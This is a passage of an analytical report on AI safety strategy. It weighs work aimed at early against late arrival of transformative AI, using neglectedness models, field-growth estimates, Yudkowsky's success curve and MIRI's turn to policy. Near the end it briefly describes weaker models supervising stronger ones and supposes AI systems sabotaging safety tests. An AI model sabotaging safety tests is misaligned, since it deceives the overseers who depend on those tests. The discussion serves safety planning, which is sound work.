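Only the lowest effort estimate reverses the result by itself. The ratio would be 0.12 with all three inputs at their lowest and 153 with all three at their highest. Probably nobody held either set of extreme views, but he noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's might change a definite preference for early work into an equally definite one for late work.

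The assumption that success rises with the logarithm of effort matters about as much as the estimates do. If the value of an extra unit of effort fell with the square root of total effort instead, the medians would give 1.04, making the two kinds of work almost equally valuable. They would give 33 if the value fell with the square of total effort.

### When work attracts more work

The first model assumes that her work doesn't change how much anyone else does. But a good paper can draw in students, who later train students of their own. Cotton-Barratt's second model goes to the opposite extreme and assumes that if someone raises the total work done so far by 1%, the total will be 1% higher at every later date than it would otherwise have been.

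Let h be the work done on a problem up to now, without any future work. One more unit raises the final total by a fraction 1/h, whenever the deadline falls. Since the chance of success depends on the logarithm of the total, this adds the same amount to it in 3 years or in 50. The deadline drops out, which leaves

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

The estimates of h(L)/h(S) ranged from 1 to 10, with a median of 3. The median gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which would make work on late AI about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI. With either of the two highest estimates, 6.5 and 10, work on early AI would again be more valuable.

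He built the models to err in different directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The second assumes the field grows exponentially until the deadline, however distant, which he thought was probably unrealistic and too favorable to work on late AI. He tentatively concluded that the field should pay more attention to early AI, and that work on late AI was mainly useful for attracting attention and further work.

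The two models also explain why people cite the growth of the field on both sides of this debate. Forethought counts it in favour of long timelines, since money, researchers and knowledge all have longer to compound. Its note puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, at 10–25% a year. In the first model, the same growth favours short timelines, because everyone else's future work makes a researcher's own work a smaller share of the total. These claims are compatible, because her share stays the same if her contribution grows as fast as the field, through students or investments, but shrinks every year if her contribution doesn't grow.

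### How much the field has grown

The estimates from 2015 are out of date. More than half of the "soon" period has passed, and expectations have shifted since Cotton-Barratt wrote in 2015 that almost everyone considered late arrival much more likely. In *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, says that people long expected AGI to be many decades away, and now mostly expect it between the next few years and 20 years from now.

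Work aimed at early AI has also changed. In the discussion under *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, which announced the 2015 paper, a reader asked what such work would look like. The reply suggested studying the likeliest designs for AI, finding ways to contain it and collecting data on human values, but conceded that all of this might turn out to be useless. Today a researcher can aim at early AI simply by experimenting on existing models.

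About 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022. By September 2025 there were roughly 1,100, of whom about 600 did technical research and 500 did governance, advocacy and similar work. That is growth of 40% a year, but some of it is due to the later count including more organisations. A curve fitted to the number of technical staff since 2010 gives growth of 21% a year. All these figures are rough guesses based largely on organisations' websites, and they miss many academics who work on safety outside safety organisations.

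Publications have grown faster. The three main machine-learning conferences accepted 9 AI safety papers in 2019, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. Two of them accepted 999 this year. These counts are approximate because an AI system classified the papers from their titles and abstracts. Only about 16% of this year's safety papers that could be checked had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with five of the nine in 2019. Most of the growth is therefore happening outside the organisations in the headcount, so the headcount probably understates how fast total effort is rising.

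Demand for AI safety staff also rose 91% in a year, according to LinkedIn figures in *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*, an October article in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. But the category includes policy work and adding safety features to products, much of which may do little about AI takeover. Demand can also rise much faster than the number of people able to do the work.

Research fellowships in AI safety expected 2,000 to 2,500 graduates this year, about twice the size of the whole field in 2025. But most are quite junior, and there are too few experienced researchers to supervise them. More money wouldn't quickly remove this limit. Forethought expects that on short timelines the field will run short of talent before funding, since new projects and researchers need time to get going. Researcher-years are therefore a better unit for r than dollars. Growth of around 20% a year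 seems a reasonable central guess, with 10% as a cautious one.

### The same sum with present numbers

Suppose the early deadline is 3 years away and the late one 15 years away, in late 2029 and late 2041. If the field does one unit of work in the coming year and grows at a yearly rate g, its total over T years is

((1 + g)^T − 1) ÷ g

The effort so far also belongs in r. If the field has grown by 20% a year, its past work totals about five units.

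| Yearly growth from now on | Effort over 3 years | Effort over 15 years | Ratio, new work only | Ratio, including past work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 31.8 | 9.6 | 4.4 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 72.0 | 19.8 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 4.0 | 167.3 | 41.9 | 19.2 |

New effort before the late deadline is about 10 times new effort before the early one at 10% growth, and about 20 times at 20%. Counting past work roughly halves these ratios, because it helps with both problems. The true ratio is between those in the last two columns, since some past work was about kinds of AI that nobody went on to build.

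For the first model, the next table uses the lower ratios and keeps the 2015 median of 1.5 for relevance. For the second, it sets h(L)/h(S) to one third, which assumes that early AI has received three times as much work as late AI. The median respondent in 2015 thought the reverse, but much of the field now studies current models. The one-third value is a guess, because nobody has counted past work by the arrival date it was meant for.

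| Odds of early to late arrival | First model, 10% growth | First model, 20% growth | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 80 (Ord, counting the next five years as early) | 1.7 | 3.3 | 0.08 |
| 50 to 50 (Greenblatt, for full automation of AI research) | 6.6 | 13 | 0.33 |
| 60 to 40 (the researcher with two offers) | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |

With Ord's odds and 20% growth, the first model gives 3.3, the same as in 2015. The match is a coincidence, but the result shows that the neglectedness argument depends little on believing that AI will probably arrive early. At even odds, the model gives early work 13 times as much value.

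Under the second model, late work now counts for more in every row, even for someone who thinks early arrival is likelier. The two models differed by a factor of five in 2015, and with these inputs and 20% growth they differ by a factor of 40. So the result depends heavily on how much further work an extra year of research brings in.

With 20% growth, the second model requires one extra researcher-year now to bring in about 14 others by late 2041. Someone who writes the standard textbook or starts a good training programme could have that effect. It is hard to believe that an ordinary research project would, particularly when the field's growth seems to come mostly from alarming events and more capable models, which would attract people anyway. The first model is probably closer for the researcher's own projects, while the second deserves the most weight for field-building.

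### If the field stops growing

No field grows by 20% a year forever. If alignment research grew that fast for five years and then levelled off, the effort ratio would fall from 8.9 to 3.8, leaving early work with a much smaller advantage.

An AI winter, a long slump in AI progress and funding, would do more damage, and might leave very late worlds as neglected as early ones. Donors would lose interest, and critics would point to confident predictions of AGI by 2030. Cotton-Barratt warned in 2015 that if work on early AI became too prominent and conveyed confidence that AI was coming soon, it could look silly when nothing happened and make it harder to get attention for the later danger. He thought people could guard against this.

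Suppose the field grows by 20% a year until late 2029, then collapses to a tenth of its present size and stays there. By late 2041 it will have done only 1.14 times as much work as it had by 2029. If all work counts equally, this ratio can't fall below 1, because the 2041 total includes everything done before 2029. But if AI then comes from a new technology, and only a fifth of the pre-2029 work still applies, the relevant total by 2041 is about a third of the total available for a 2029 deadline. Research that still applies, as theorists hope theirs will, would then be worth more if AI arrives in 2041 than if it arrives in 2029, before accounting for the probability of each date.

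Even a modest chance of a winter matters. When r is uncertain, the right quantity to average is 1/r (a point from the 2015 paper), which gives extra weight to cases where the field is small. The following figures assume that growth is 20% if there is no winter and that past work stays relevant.

| Chance of a winter, given late arrival | Effective effort ratio |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.9 |
| 10% | 5.3 |
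| 30% | 2.9 |

The chance in the first column should be higher than most people would give for a winter in general. If transformative AI still hasn't arrived by 2041, something must have held it back, and a crash is an obvious candidate, even though METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is no sign of a slump.

A long pause could also delay transformative AI, and a society that had agreed to one would presumably take the danger seriously and fund plenty of safety research. In that case, the late world would be less neglected than the table suggests. A crash might not discredit the field. If transformative AI is 20 or 30 years away, AI will probably still be doing impressive new things in the 2030s, and people who raised the alarm in 2026 wouldn't necessarily look foolish. A crash could even help people who work on regulation, because AI companies would have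 less money and political influence to resist it.

Early worlds could also receive more effort than the growth rates suggest. *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), describes a surge in public attention to AI risk in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger of extinction and the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. If this led the field to double in size in each of the next two years and then stay at that size, its total effort by late 2029, including past work, would be 12 units instead of 8.6, and the effort ratio would fall to 5.

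However, a surge of attention takes time to become useful research, and three years isn't long to train someone. Forethought also expects late worlds to gain more from such a response, because governments and philanthropists would have longer to notice the danger and takeoff would probably be slower. A slower takeoff could leave a long period when people can use AI systems as researchers. Projections of human headcount exclude this AI labour, so they may greatly understate total effort in late worlds.

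### How crowded the researcher's own subject is

So far, r has included everyone in the field, but most of them do work that is nothing like the researcher's fifteen-year programme. Of the roughly 620 people at active technical safety organisations in 2025, about eight worked at organisations devoted to agent foundations. Of the 2,328 safety papers that the three conferences have accepted since 2019, 27 were on agent foundations and 657 were on interpretability. The headcount leaves out theorists who work alone, in universities or inside broader organisations, and many theorists don't publish at these conferences, but the subject is still clearly tiny.

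If those eight people stayed for fifteen years and nobody joined them, they would do 120 researcher-years of work. She would increase that by an eighth if she joined them for the whole period. A field of 1,100 people that grew by 20% a year would do about 79,000 researcher-years in the same time, and she would add 0.02%.

The relevant total depends on whether other research can do the same job as hers. If experiments on successive models would eventually make AI safe without a theory of agency, the 79,000 researcher-years make her work less necessary. If some part of the problem needs a theory, the 120 are a better guide to how much she could add. She can't be sure which is true, so her estimate should include the chance that everybody else's work succeeds without her.

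A neglected subject may also be a poor one to enter, because other researchers may have looked at it and found it unpromising. And the logarithmic formula only works once total effort is within the range of possible difficulties. If a theory of agency needs at least 10,000 researcher-years, going from 120 to 135 does nothing by itself. In that case, neglectedness is a reason for her to recruit more theorists, but not to expect much from her own proofs.

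### Work that later recruits can't replace

The most serious problem with the model is that it adds up effort from different years as if it were interchangeable. Once r has been weighted for relevance, a year of work in 2027 counts the same as a year of work in 2040. This is reasonable for research that people can divide among themselves.

For work of that kind, the earlier rule for dividing up a field assigns too many researchers to late arrival. The rule put 100 of 400 researchers on late arrival when late arrival had a 10% probability and three times as much gain per doubling as early arrival. But it left out the work people could do after the early deadline had passed. If AI hasn't arrived by late 2029, all 400 can switch to late arrival and put in another 4,800 researcher-years before 2041. Even if all 400 spent the next three years on early arrival, one more researcher-year on early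 arrival would still be worth 12 times as much as one on late arrival. Models of how to schedule spending over time also start from the fact that people can work on late arrival after the early deadline has passed.

A programme with twelve years of serial steps is different, because someone has to start it by late 2029 to finish by late 2041. The field will supply 72 units of effort over fifteen years, but only the part that others spend on slow research in the next three years could make her first steps redundant. If AI arrives by 2029, her programme gives no direct help, however neglected that scenario is.

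So she shouldn't compare early and late arrival for the same kind of work. She should compare fast work in early worlds with slow work in late ones. Let f be the share of the field's effort that goes to slow research. Let k be the good done by 1% more effort on slow research if AI arrives late, divided by the good done by 1% more effort on fast work if AI arrives early. Since both kinds of effort are now counted over the same three years, r cancels out apart from the share f:

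value of fast work ÷ value of slow work = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × f/k

Slow work is better when this is below 1, which requires k to exceed the product of the other three terms. Suppose slow research gets 5% of the field's effort, several times the share agent foundations seems to get, and relevance stays at 1.5.

| Odds of early to late arrival | Smallest k at which slow work is better |
|---|---|
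| 20 to 80 | 2% |
| 50 to 50 | 8% |
| 60 to 40 | 11% |
| 90 to 10 | 68% |

At 60 to 40 odds in favor of early arrival, the first model made fast work for early arrival 20 times as valuable as fast work for late arrival. But slow work is the better choice if 1% more slow research does more than about 11% as much good as 1% more fast research. For a moonshot, this ratio (k) is probably well below 1, because a moonshot usually remains likely to fail even with extra effort. It could plausibly be above 11% if the theory is really needed when AI arrives late, and below 2% if the theory would probably fail or turn out to be unnecessary. At 90 to 10, a researcher choosing a moonshot would need to believe that 1% more work on it does two thirds as much good as 1% more of the best fast work, and very few moonshots could justify that belief.

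## Whether short-timeline worlds can still be saved

Neglectedness is a reason to prepare for early arrival only if preparation could change the outcome. Some researchers think it probably couldn't. If AI arrives by 2030, they expect a catastrophe almost regardless of what the field does, so they would put their effort into worlds where success is possible. The argument for acting as if timelines are long relies on some version of this claim, so its strength depends on how hopeless short-timeline worlds are.

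### Yudkowsky's curve

The idea goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In November 2017 he published *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue between Coral, a computer-security expert, and Amber, an investor. Amber has backed a startup whose drones will buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. The man running it hasn't seriously considered that somebody might trick the drones into handing over money, so Amber wants Coral to give him a few tips. She says that even raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be worth a lot.

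Coral answers that such help multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against the project are a million to one and tactful advice improves them fivefold, they are still 200,000 to one. The same improvement would raise a project's chance of success from 15% to 47%. Coral would gladly look for improvements at a project like that, but recommends giving up on this one.

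In his April 2022 "death with dignity" post, Yudkowsky placed humanity near the bottom of the same curve. He thought doubling its chance of survival would take it from 0% to 0%, rounded to the nearest percentage point. To keep people motivated, he suggested scoring their work in log odds, so that each doubling of the odds earns one point of "dignity" however bad the odds are. He also related his own effort to the curve, saying he had worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when the chance of survival looked closer to 50%, and was trying a little less hard by 2022.

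Neither post recommends betting that AI will arrive late. Scoring in log odds wouldn't support that bet, because doubling the odds of success adds the same amount to the score in a hopeless world as in a promising one. Someone choosing which world to plan for has to use ordinary probabilities.

### What extra effort is worth on the curve

Let p be the chance of success and r the total effort that the problem will receive. If success follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of effort, then

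p ÷ (1 − p) = c × r^k

The constant c reflects how easy the problem is, and k reflects how strongly the odds respond to effort. When k is 1, doubling the effort doubles the odds. One more unit of effort raises the chance of success by

k × p(1 − p) ÷ r

If k is the same in both worlds, it cancels when we compare them. Dividing by r is the neglectedness rule from Cotton-Barratt's model. The factor p(1 − p) from the earlier examples adjusts for hopelessness.

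Suppose, for illustration, that a short-timeline world receives one unit of effort and has a 5% chance of success, while a long-timeline world receives ten units and has a 50% chance. Multiplying the chance of success by the chance of failure and dividing by effort gives 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1 = 0.0475 for the short world and 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.025 for the long one. An extra unit of work therefore does nearly twice as much good in the short world, although success there is a tenth as likely. If the two worlds are equally probable, extra work is worth more in the long one only if the chance of success in the short one is below about 2.6%.

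The next table gives this threshold for other odds and other amounts of effort, keeping a 50% chance of success in the long world.

| Odds of early to late arrival | Late world gets 5 times the effort | Late world gets 10 times the effort | Late world gets 20 times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 80 | 28% | 11% | 5.3% |
| 50 to 50 | 5.3% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| 60 to 40 | 3.5% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 90 to 10 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

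Someone with Ord's odds can therefore favor long-timeline worlds even if they think short-timeline worlds are merely difficult to save, but someone who expects AI soon would have to think short-timeline worlds are close to lost to do the same.

The large difference between the two worlds also needs explaining. If they differed only in effort, going from 2.6% to 50% with ten times the effort would mean that each doubling of effort multiplied the odds by about three, and going from 0.1% to 50% would mean that each doubling multiplied them by eight. Few research fields seem to reward extra effort that steeply. A gap this large is easier to believe if the late world has something besides more effort, such as time for research with many steps that must be done in order.

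The argument also holds only if success is reasonably likely in the late world. When both chances are small, the score is close to p ÷ r. If the chance of success is 5% in the late world and 0.5% in the early one, success is ten times as likely in the late world, but that world is also a tenth as neglected, so extra work is worth about the same in each.

These thresholds apply to work that someone could aim at either date. The researcher's fifteen-year programme does nothing in 2030, so she can choose it without thinking 2030 hopeless. Suppose the 2030 column of her table assumes a 20% chance of success. At her original odds, the programme becomes her best plan once she lowers that chance to about 12%. If she gave 2030 a 90% probability, she would have to lower the chance of success to about 1.8%.

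### Doubt about hopelessness

Few people can be sure that a problem nobody has faced before is hopeless. Suppose the researcher has 90% credence that the chance of success in the short world is 0.1%, and 10% credence that she is too pessimistic and it is really 30%. The short world then scores

0.9 × 0.001 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.7 ≈ 0.022

The long world still scores 0.025, so the two worlds are almost level. If she had been certain of the 0.1% figure, the long world would have scored 25 times as much as the short one. If she gave the hopeful view 12% credence instead of 10%, she should favor the short world.

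She has to average the scores here rather than the chances of success, because the two methods give different answers. Her average chance is about 3.1%, which would score 0.030 and put the short world ahead. Because the curve bends, extra work helps more when everyone agrees on a 3.1% chance than when the 3.1% is an average of near-certain failure and a fair chance.

The long world's odds should be split in the same way. A 50% chance of success there might be an even split between a view on which success is 10% likely and one on which it is 90% likely. The long world would then score only 0.009, less than half the short world's 0.022. If AI's late arrival made success very likely without her, the long world would score even lower.

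About 96% of the short world's score comes from the hopeful view, which she thinks is probably wrong. Her work on early arrival should therefore be the kind that would help if that view were right. A commenter responding to Yudkowsky's 2022 post similarly argued that it makes sense for someone maximising the chance of survival to favor actions that would help if the world is nearer the middle of the curve.

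There is a reasonable case for that much doubt. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues acknowledged in the comments that most people working full-time on alignment were far less pessimistic than he was. A reader who upvoted the post put the chance of success at about 30%. Both were discussing humanity's prospects in general, and they might have been more pessimistic about a 2030 arrival. Still, a researcher would need a good reason to give everyone who disagrees with her less than a tenth of the weight.

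### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted most of Yudkowsky's strategy but wanted a less depressing name for it. He took "play to your outs" from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, where an "out" is a draw that would let a losing player win. A player who is far behind gains nothing by losing more slowly, so she should work out which cards could still save her and play as if one of them were coming, while remembering that it probably isn't.

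If the field would have almost no chance of success with AI arriving in 2030 but a fair chance with AI arriving in 2045, the advice favors planning for the later date. Delaney lists this argument among the reasons to favor long timelines. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely might expect that AI arrived late in most of the worlds that avoid catastrophe.

That may be true and still be a poor guide to where to work. Under the researcher's original odds, the chance of success is 5% if AI arrives early and 50% if it arrives late. Humanity then avoids catastrophe 23% of the time, and AI arrives late in 87% of those cases. But an extra unit of work that could go to either date is worth 0.6 × 0.0475 = 0.0285 if she aims it at early arrival and 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.01 if she aims it at late arrival. Most of the late successes would have happened without her, so she should aim for the worlds where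 her work makes the most difference, even if those worlds are less likely to go well.

Commenters also told Ladish that the comparison with cards is flawed, because a player knows what is in her deck, while nobody knows all the ways AI might go well. A player might survive because her opponent does less damage than she feared over the next few turns. If so, ordinary good play serves her better than staking everything on one card. Another commenter imagined a hundred people, each playing to a different out and getting in one another's way.

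Ladish agreed that outs were hard to find and said he didn't know of any. He thought playing to one's outs might mean spending most of one's time looking for them, such as alignment strategies that could work or ways to gain time. This makes the advice more sensible but weakens its support for any particular programme. A researcher who doesn't know whether her theory is an out has a reason to learn this early rather than wait fifteen years for the answer.

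Tsvi Benson-Tilsen is the clearest current defender of the argument. In his August 2026 *FAQ*, he writes that if AGI is coming in five years "there just aren't many outs" unless alignment is easy. He doesn't think it is, and compares solving it in fifteen years to the ancient Greeks trying to reach the moon in that time. He therefore recommends making people more intelligent through reprogenetics, a position that gives the fifteen-year programme little support.

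### Convenient assumptions

Yudkowsky warned against a version of this reasoning in his 2022 post, which describes someone with a clever scheme for saving the world. The scheme will almost certainly fail, but she argues that everyone is dead if it does, so she may as well assume it will work. He objected that people rarely stop at one such assumption. They meet another unwelcome fact, reason that they are doomed if it is true, and assume that away too. Soon they are planning for a world that almost certainly isn't the real one. He thought that if expected value ever justified staking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could do it only once.

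The researcher could easily fall into this. She starts by assuming that AI arrives late, which she thinks is 40% likely. Then she assumes that her theory describes the right kind of agent (say 25%), that an AI company will use it (30%), and that takeoff will be slow enough to apply it (50%). Each assumption seems forgivable, since the programme is useless without it. If each percentage is conditional on the earlier assumptions, the chance that all four hold is 1.5%.

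Legitimate weighting includes those probabilities. In her table, she gave the programme 6 units of good if AI arrives in 2045, for an expected score of 2.4. If she had already allowed for the theory being wrong or unused when she chose 6, the expected score is still 2.4. If she chose 6 while imagining that everything went well, the expected score is 0.015 × 6 = 0.09, and the programme is far from her best plan. Her other plans need the same check. She may have given her two-year project 3 units on the assumption that a company would act on what her monitors found.

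Putting the probabilities back doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky, because the estimates may be far too high. He wrote that in a domain as new and complicated as alignment, a plan that seems 40% likely to work has essentially no chance. He also thought that people who dismiss objections with "otherwise we're all doomed" tend to do harm, partly by taking resources from efforts aimed at the situation they believe they are in. He expected that in any world that survives, people would have kept facing their real situation and been ready for unexpected luck.

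This would count heavily against a theorist who stopped following current AI because she had decided to assume that advanced AI will arrive in 2045, but much less against one who thinks 2030 is more likely, says so, and has worked out that her work is more useful if she is wrong. Nor does everyone consider late arrival improbable, since Ord's forecast makes it more likely than not.

Ladish distinguished between assuming something unlikely because it is comforting and assuming something that has to happen for humanity to survive. He expected any successful plan to need several things to go right, and thought it legitimate to work on one of them even if the others were unlikely. If safe AI requires fifteen years of consecutive theoretical steps, then every world that gets it has those fifteen years, and a researcher who assumes them neglects no world that could be saved. But if a quicker method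 might work, a long timeline is only one of several hopeful scenarios, and the researcher has to show that it is the best one to work on.

People on both sides have motives that can bias their estimates of these probabilities. A mathematician who enjoys agent foundations can keep doing it with a clear conscience if she believes nothing she does could help by 2030. She also doesn't have to learn to run experiments or deal with politicians. People whose own research has failed may conclude too quickly that everyone else's will fail too.

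On the other side, someone with a job at a leading AI company has motives to believe that the next three years are decisive and that people in her position can still affect them. It is also unpleasant to believe that the situation is hopeless. Ladish had spoken to a leading alignment researcher who had lost some motivation because of Yudkowsky's constant talk of plans failing, and people may resist such a discouraging belief even when the evidence for it is good.

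The researcher can reduce this problem by writing down her estimate for 2030, and what would change it, before she works out which plan it favors. If she would choose the fifteen-year programme whether the chance were 1% or 20%, she isn't choosing it because the 2030 case is hopeless.

### Making timelines longer

So far, this report has treated AI's arrival date as something to forecast, but people can also try to delay it. Even if research looks unable to save the worlds where AI would arrive early, political efforts to delay it may still work.

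MIRI has made this choice. It began in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, and turned to alignment around 2003 after Yudkowsky realised that greater intelligence wouldn't bring greater morality. It concentrated on agent foundations from 2013 and on a more engineering-heavy programme from 2017. By the end of 2020, its leaders judged that this programme had largely failed. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon (2024) announced that the institute had been pursuing policy, communications and research since 2023, and that research would probably have the lowest priority of the three.

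Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, gave two reasons. The institute had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and politicians and the public had reacted to warnings about extinction far more sensibly than it had expected. At a Senate forum in 2023, for example, the majority leader opened by asking the participants for their probability of doom. MIRI now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Failing that, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop a dangerous project later. Bourgon thought these efforts very unlikely to succeed, but wrote that "all other plans we know of seem even less likely to succeed."

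An autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers found a median forecast of nine years until AGI and a mean of 14.6. The institute was giving up hope that nine years of research would be enough, so it was pessimistic even about much of what others would call medium timelines. It continued some alignment research, but had become more pessimistic about that work's chances of success unless policy gave the field more time.

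One staff member dissented in the announcement. This person agreed that MIRI could help with policy in the short term, but thought its medium- and long-term advantage was in research. The dissenter wanted technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards and ways to measure compliance, and expected to achieve more over the next one to three years by persuading decision-makers at AI companies than by seeking substantial regulation. A harsher commenter predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research.

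MIRI has stayed on this course. According to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, it had about seven full-time people on communications in December 2025, along with a governance team, and still supported a small amount of alignment research. Its *Summary* (2026) of a draft international agreement, published in May, continued to call for a halt. In June, *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) listed six new papers from MIRI's governance team. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) sets out the draft in full. The agreement would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence and provide several ways to verify compliance. Scher and colleagues believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concede that the political will doesn't exist and that advances in AI could make the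 agreement less effective.

Michael Dickens, the commenter who told Ord that too few people were trying to lengthen timelines, leaned towards thinking a pause was the best answer even without assuming short timelines. He was less sure in that case, because some research agendas might do more good than a pause if timelines are longer. A slow-maturing research programme could be one of them.

On this curve, pessimism about early research can favor delay. Suppose a long enough delay would turn the short world, with its 5% chance of success, into the long one, with its 50% chance. If k is 1, increasing all research before the early deadline by 1% adds about 0.05 percentage points to the chance of success. A campaign for a worldwide halt would do as much good if it raised the chance of that delay by about 0.1 percentage points. If the chance of success without a delay were only 0.1%, the campaign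 would need to raise the chance of delay by only about a fiftieth as much to match the research. In a field of 1,100 people, 1% more research would take at least eleven extra researchers. Nobody knows whether eleven campaigners could make a halt 0.1 percentage points more likely, but the increase is small enough to take the possibility seriously.

This comparison assumes that the delay would help a great deal. A halt of a few months, or one that a single country ignored, would leave the chance of success close to 5%. Even fifteen more years of ordinary research might raise that chance very little if alignment is beyond people of present abilities, as Benson-Tilsen suspects. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, likewise want humanity to use a halt to enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment.

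In the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen argues that if there is a single slow route to safety, finishing it a year sooner is worth as much as making a pause last a year longer. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year without a pause, and a solution will be ready in fifteen years. The chance that the solution comes first is 0.9^15, or 20.6%. Finishing a year early raises it to 0.9^14, or 22.9%. A one-year pause has the same effect if the work continues during it, and it also helps every other slow project. A researcher would be doing very well to speed up a whole programme by a year, but delaying AI everywhere by a year would be far harder.

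Political action may also be harder when time is short. Delaney notes that people who think the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to heed calls for AI safety regulation have a reason to plan for longer timelines, when a different government might listen. If AI arrives before January 2029, federal policy could then be nearly as hard a route to safety as mathematical alignment research, unless an accident or a change in public opinion forces the administration to act.

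A theorist who accepts the case for delay can contribute without becoming a campaigner. The MIRI dissenter's proposal would use some of the theorist's skills, since a government that halts AI development needs a defensible test of when it is safe to resume. Bourgon expected regulators to find that threshold difficult to recognise. A researcher who knows what it would mean for an AI system to share its designers' goals could help define the test, and start on it without waiting until 2041 for the rest of her theory.

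## Whether slow progress makes alignment easy without moonshots

If timelines are long, the researcher has time to finish her fifteen-year programme, but so does the rest of the field have time to make progress. Most other researchers will spend those years on ordinary alignment research, in which they test each new model, fix the misbehaviour they find, and repeat the process on the next one. If that is enough to make AI safe by 2045, nobody will need her theory. So a moonshot may be least needed in the scenarios where it has time to finish.

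The score p(1 − p)/r already gives little weight to worlds where success is almost certain. But it treats all research alike, and a moonshot makes a difference only if the other research fails.

### What a moonshot is worth

The value of a moonshot is the product of three chances:

moonshot value = L × F × D

- L is the chance that AI arrives after the moonshot has matured.
- F is the chance that, if AI arrives that late, ordinary research has still failed to make it safe.
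- D is the chance that, if both of those things happen, the moonshot delivers a solution and people use it.

The product is the chance that the moonshot prevents a takeover that would otherwise have happened. It leaves out any value an unfinished theory might have for AI systems that continue it.

Suppose L is 40% and D is 5%. If ordinary research fails half the time, the moonshot is worth 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.05, or one percentage point. If ordinary research fails only 10% of the time, the same moonshot is worth 0.2 percentage points.

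This calculation keeps D fixed, which is too generous to the moonshot. If thousands of people have worked on alignment for twenty years and failed, the problem is probably harder than it looks today, and a theory is also less likely to solve it. Suppose alignment is either moderately difficult or hard. If it is moderately difficult, ordinary research fails 2% of the time and the moonshot delivers 20%. If it is hard, ordinary research fails 82% of the time and the moonshot delivers 4%. The next table compares someone who thinks alignment is probably moderately difficult with someone who leans towards hard. All the numbers are invented.

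| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that alignment is hard | 10% | 60% |
| Chance that ordinary research fails (F) | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that the moonshot delivers, before anyone knows how ordinary research went | 18.4% | 10.4% |
| Chance that the moonshot delivers, given that ordinary research failed (D) | 6.9% | 4.3% |
| Moonshot value, with a 40% chance of late arrival | 0.28 points | 0.85 points |

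The moonshot is worth three times as much to the pessimist as to the optimist, not five times. The optimist could easily overestimate its value by a factor of 2.7 by putting his overall 18.4% into the formula instead of 6.9%. In most of the cases where the moonshot delivers, he didn't need it.

How far D falls depends on why ordinary research failed. If companies had good methods but ignored them because they were racing, they would probably ignore her theory too. But if the methods worked on every system people could safely test, then failed on the first one too capable to test, that would be much weaker evidence against a theory that didn't depend on such tests.

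The researcher should check which failure rate she assumed when she gave her programme 6 units of good in 2045. If she assumed that ordinary research fails half the time, but the optimist is right, she should cut that score to about a third of its value. If she cuts the rest of the 2045 column in the same way, the expected scores are 0.8 for the fifteen-year programme, 1.7 for the narrower theory and 1.9 for the two-year project. The two-year project scores highest because most of its value comes from the case where AI arrives early.

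### Why late arrival might be safer

Forethought expects the risk of takeover to be lower if AI arrives late, and concludes that the world would then be more likely to deal with the risk adequately without the present AI safety community. This is partly because more people and money will have gone into the problem. If AI arrives in 2035 or 2045 rather than 2027, researchers will also have eight or eighteen more years of work in mathematics, philosophy, cybersecurity and other fields to build on, some of it done with help from AI.

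Late arrival could also mean a slower takeoff. AI can speed up its own development by writing better software, designing better chips, and producing more chips. Software can improve within days, while a chip factory takes years to build, and Forethought expects AI to automate the quicker kinds of improvement first. If takeoff still hasn't happened by the 2040s, better software presumably wasn't enough to cause it, so takeoff would depend more on factories. More simply, if each advance in AI is difficult and expensive, AI will arrive later and improve more slowly once it arrives.

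A slow takeoff matters because people plan to use weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. A trusted model can grade a stronger model's answers during training, monitor its behavior, find security holes before it can exploit them, and help with alignment research. If this goes well, people come to trust the stronger model and use it to supervise the next. The plan works best when each model is only slightly more capable than its supervisor. If checking a new model properly takes three months, a one-year takeoff leaves time for four checks and a six-year takeoff leaves time for twenty-four, so each check in the slower takeoff has to cover only a sixth as much progress.

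A slow takeoff also gives institutions time to act on what they learn. A government that discovers in January that AI systems have been sabotaging safety tests might pass a law by the following year, which would be too late if the takeoff lasted only one year.

### Why it might not be

Forethought thinks that AI is safer overall if it arrives later. Its main reason for doubt is that the current way of building AI may be unusually safe. Today's models learn first from a huge amount of human writing, which gives them a good understanding of what people value before developers train them to act on it. It would probably be much harder to give human goals to an AI that had learned from scratch to win strategy games such as *StarCraft*. The later AI arrives, the more likely developers are to have switched to another method.

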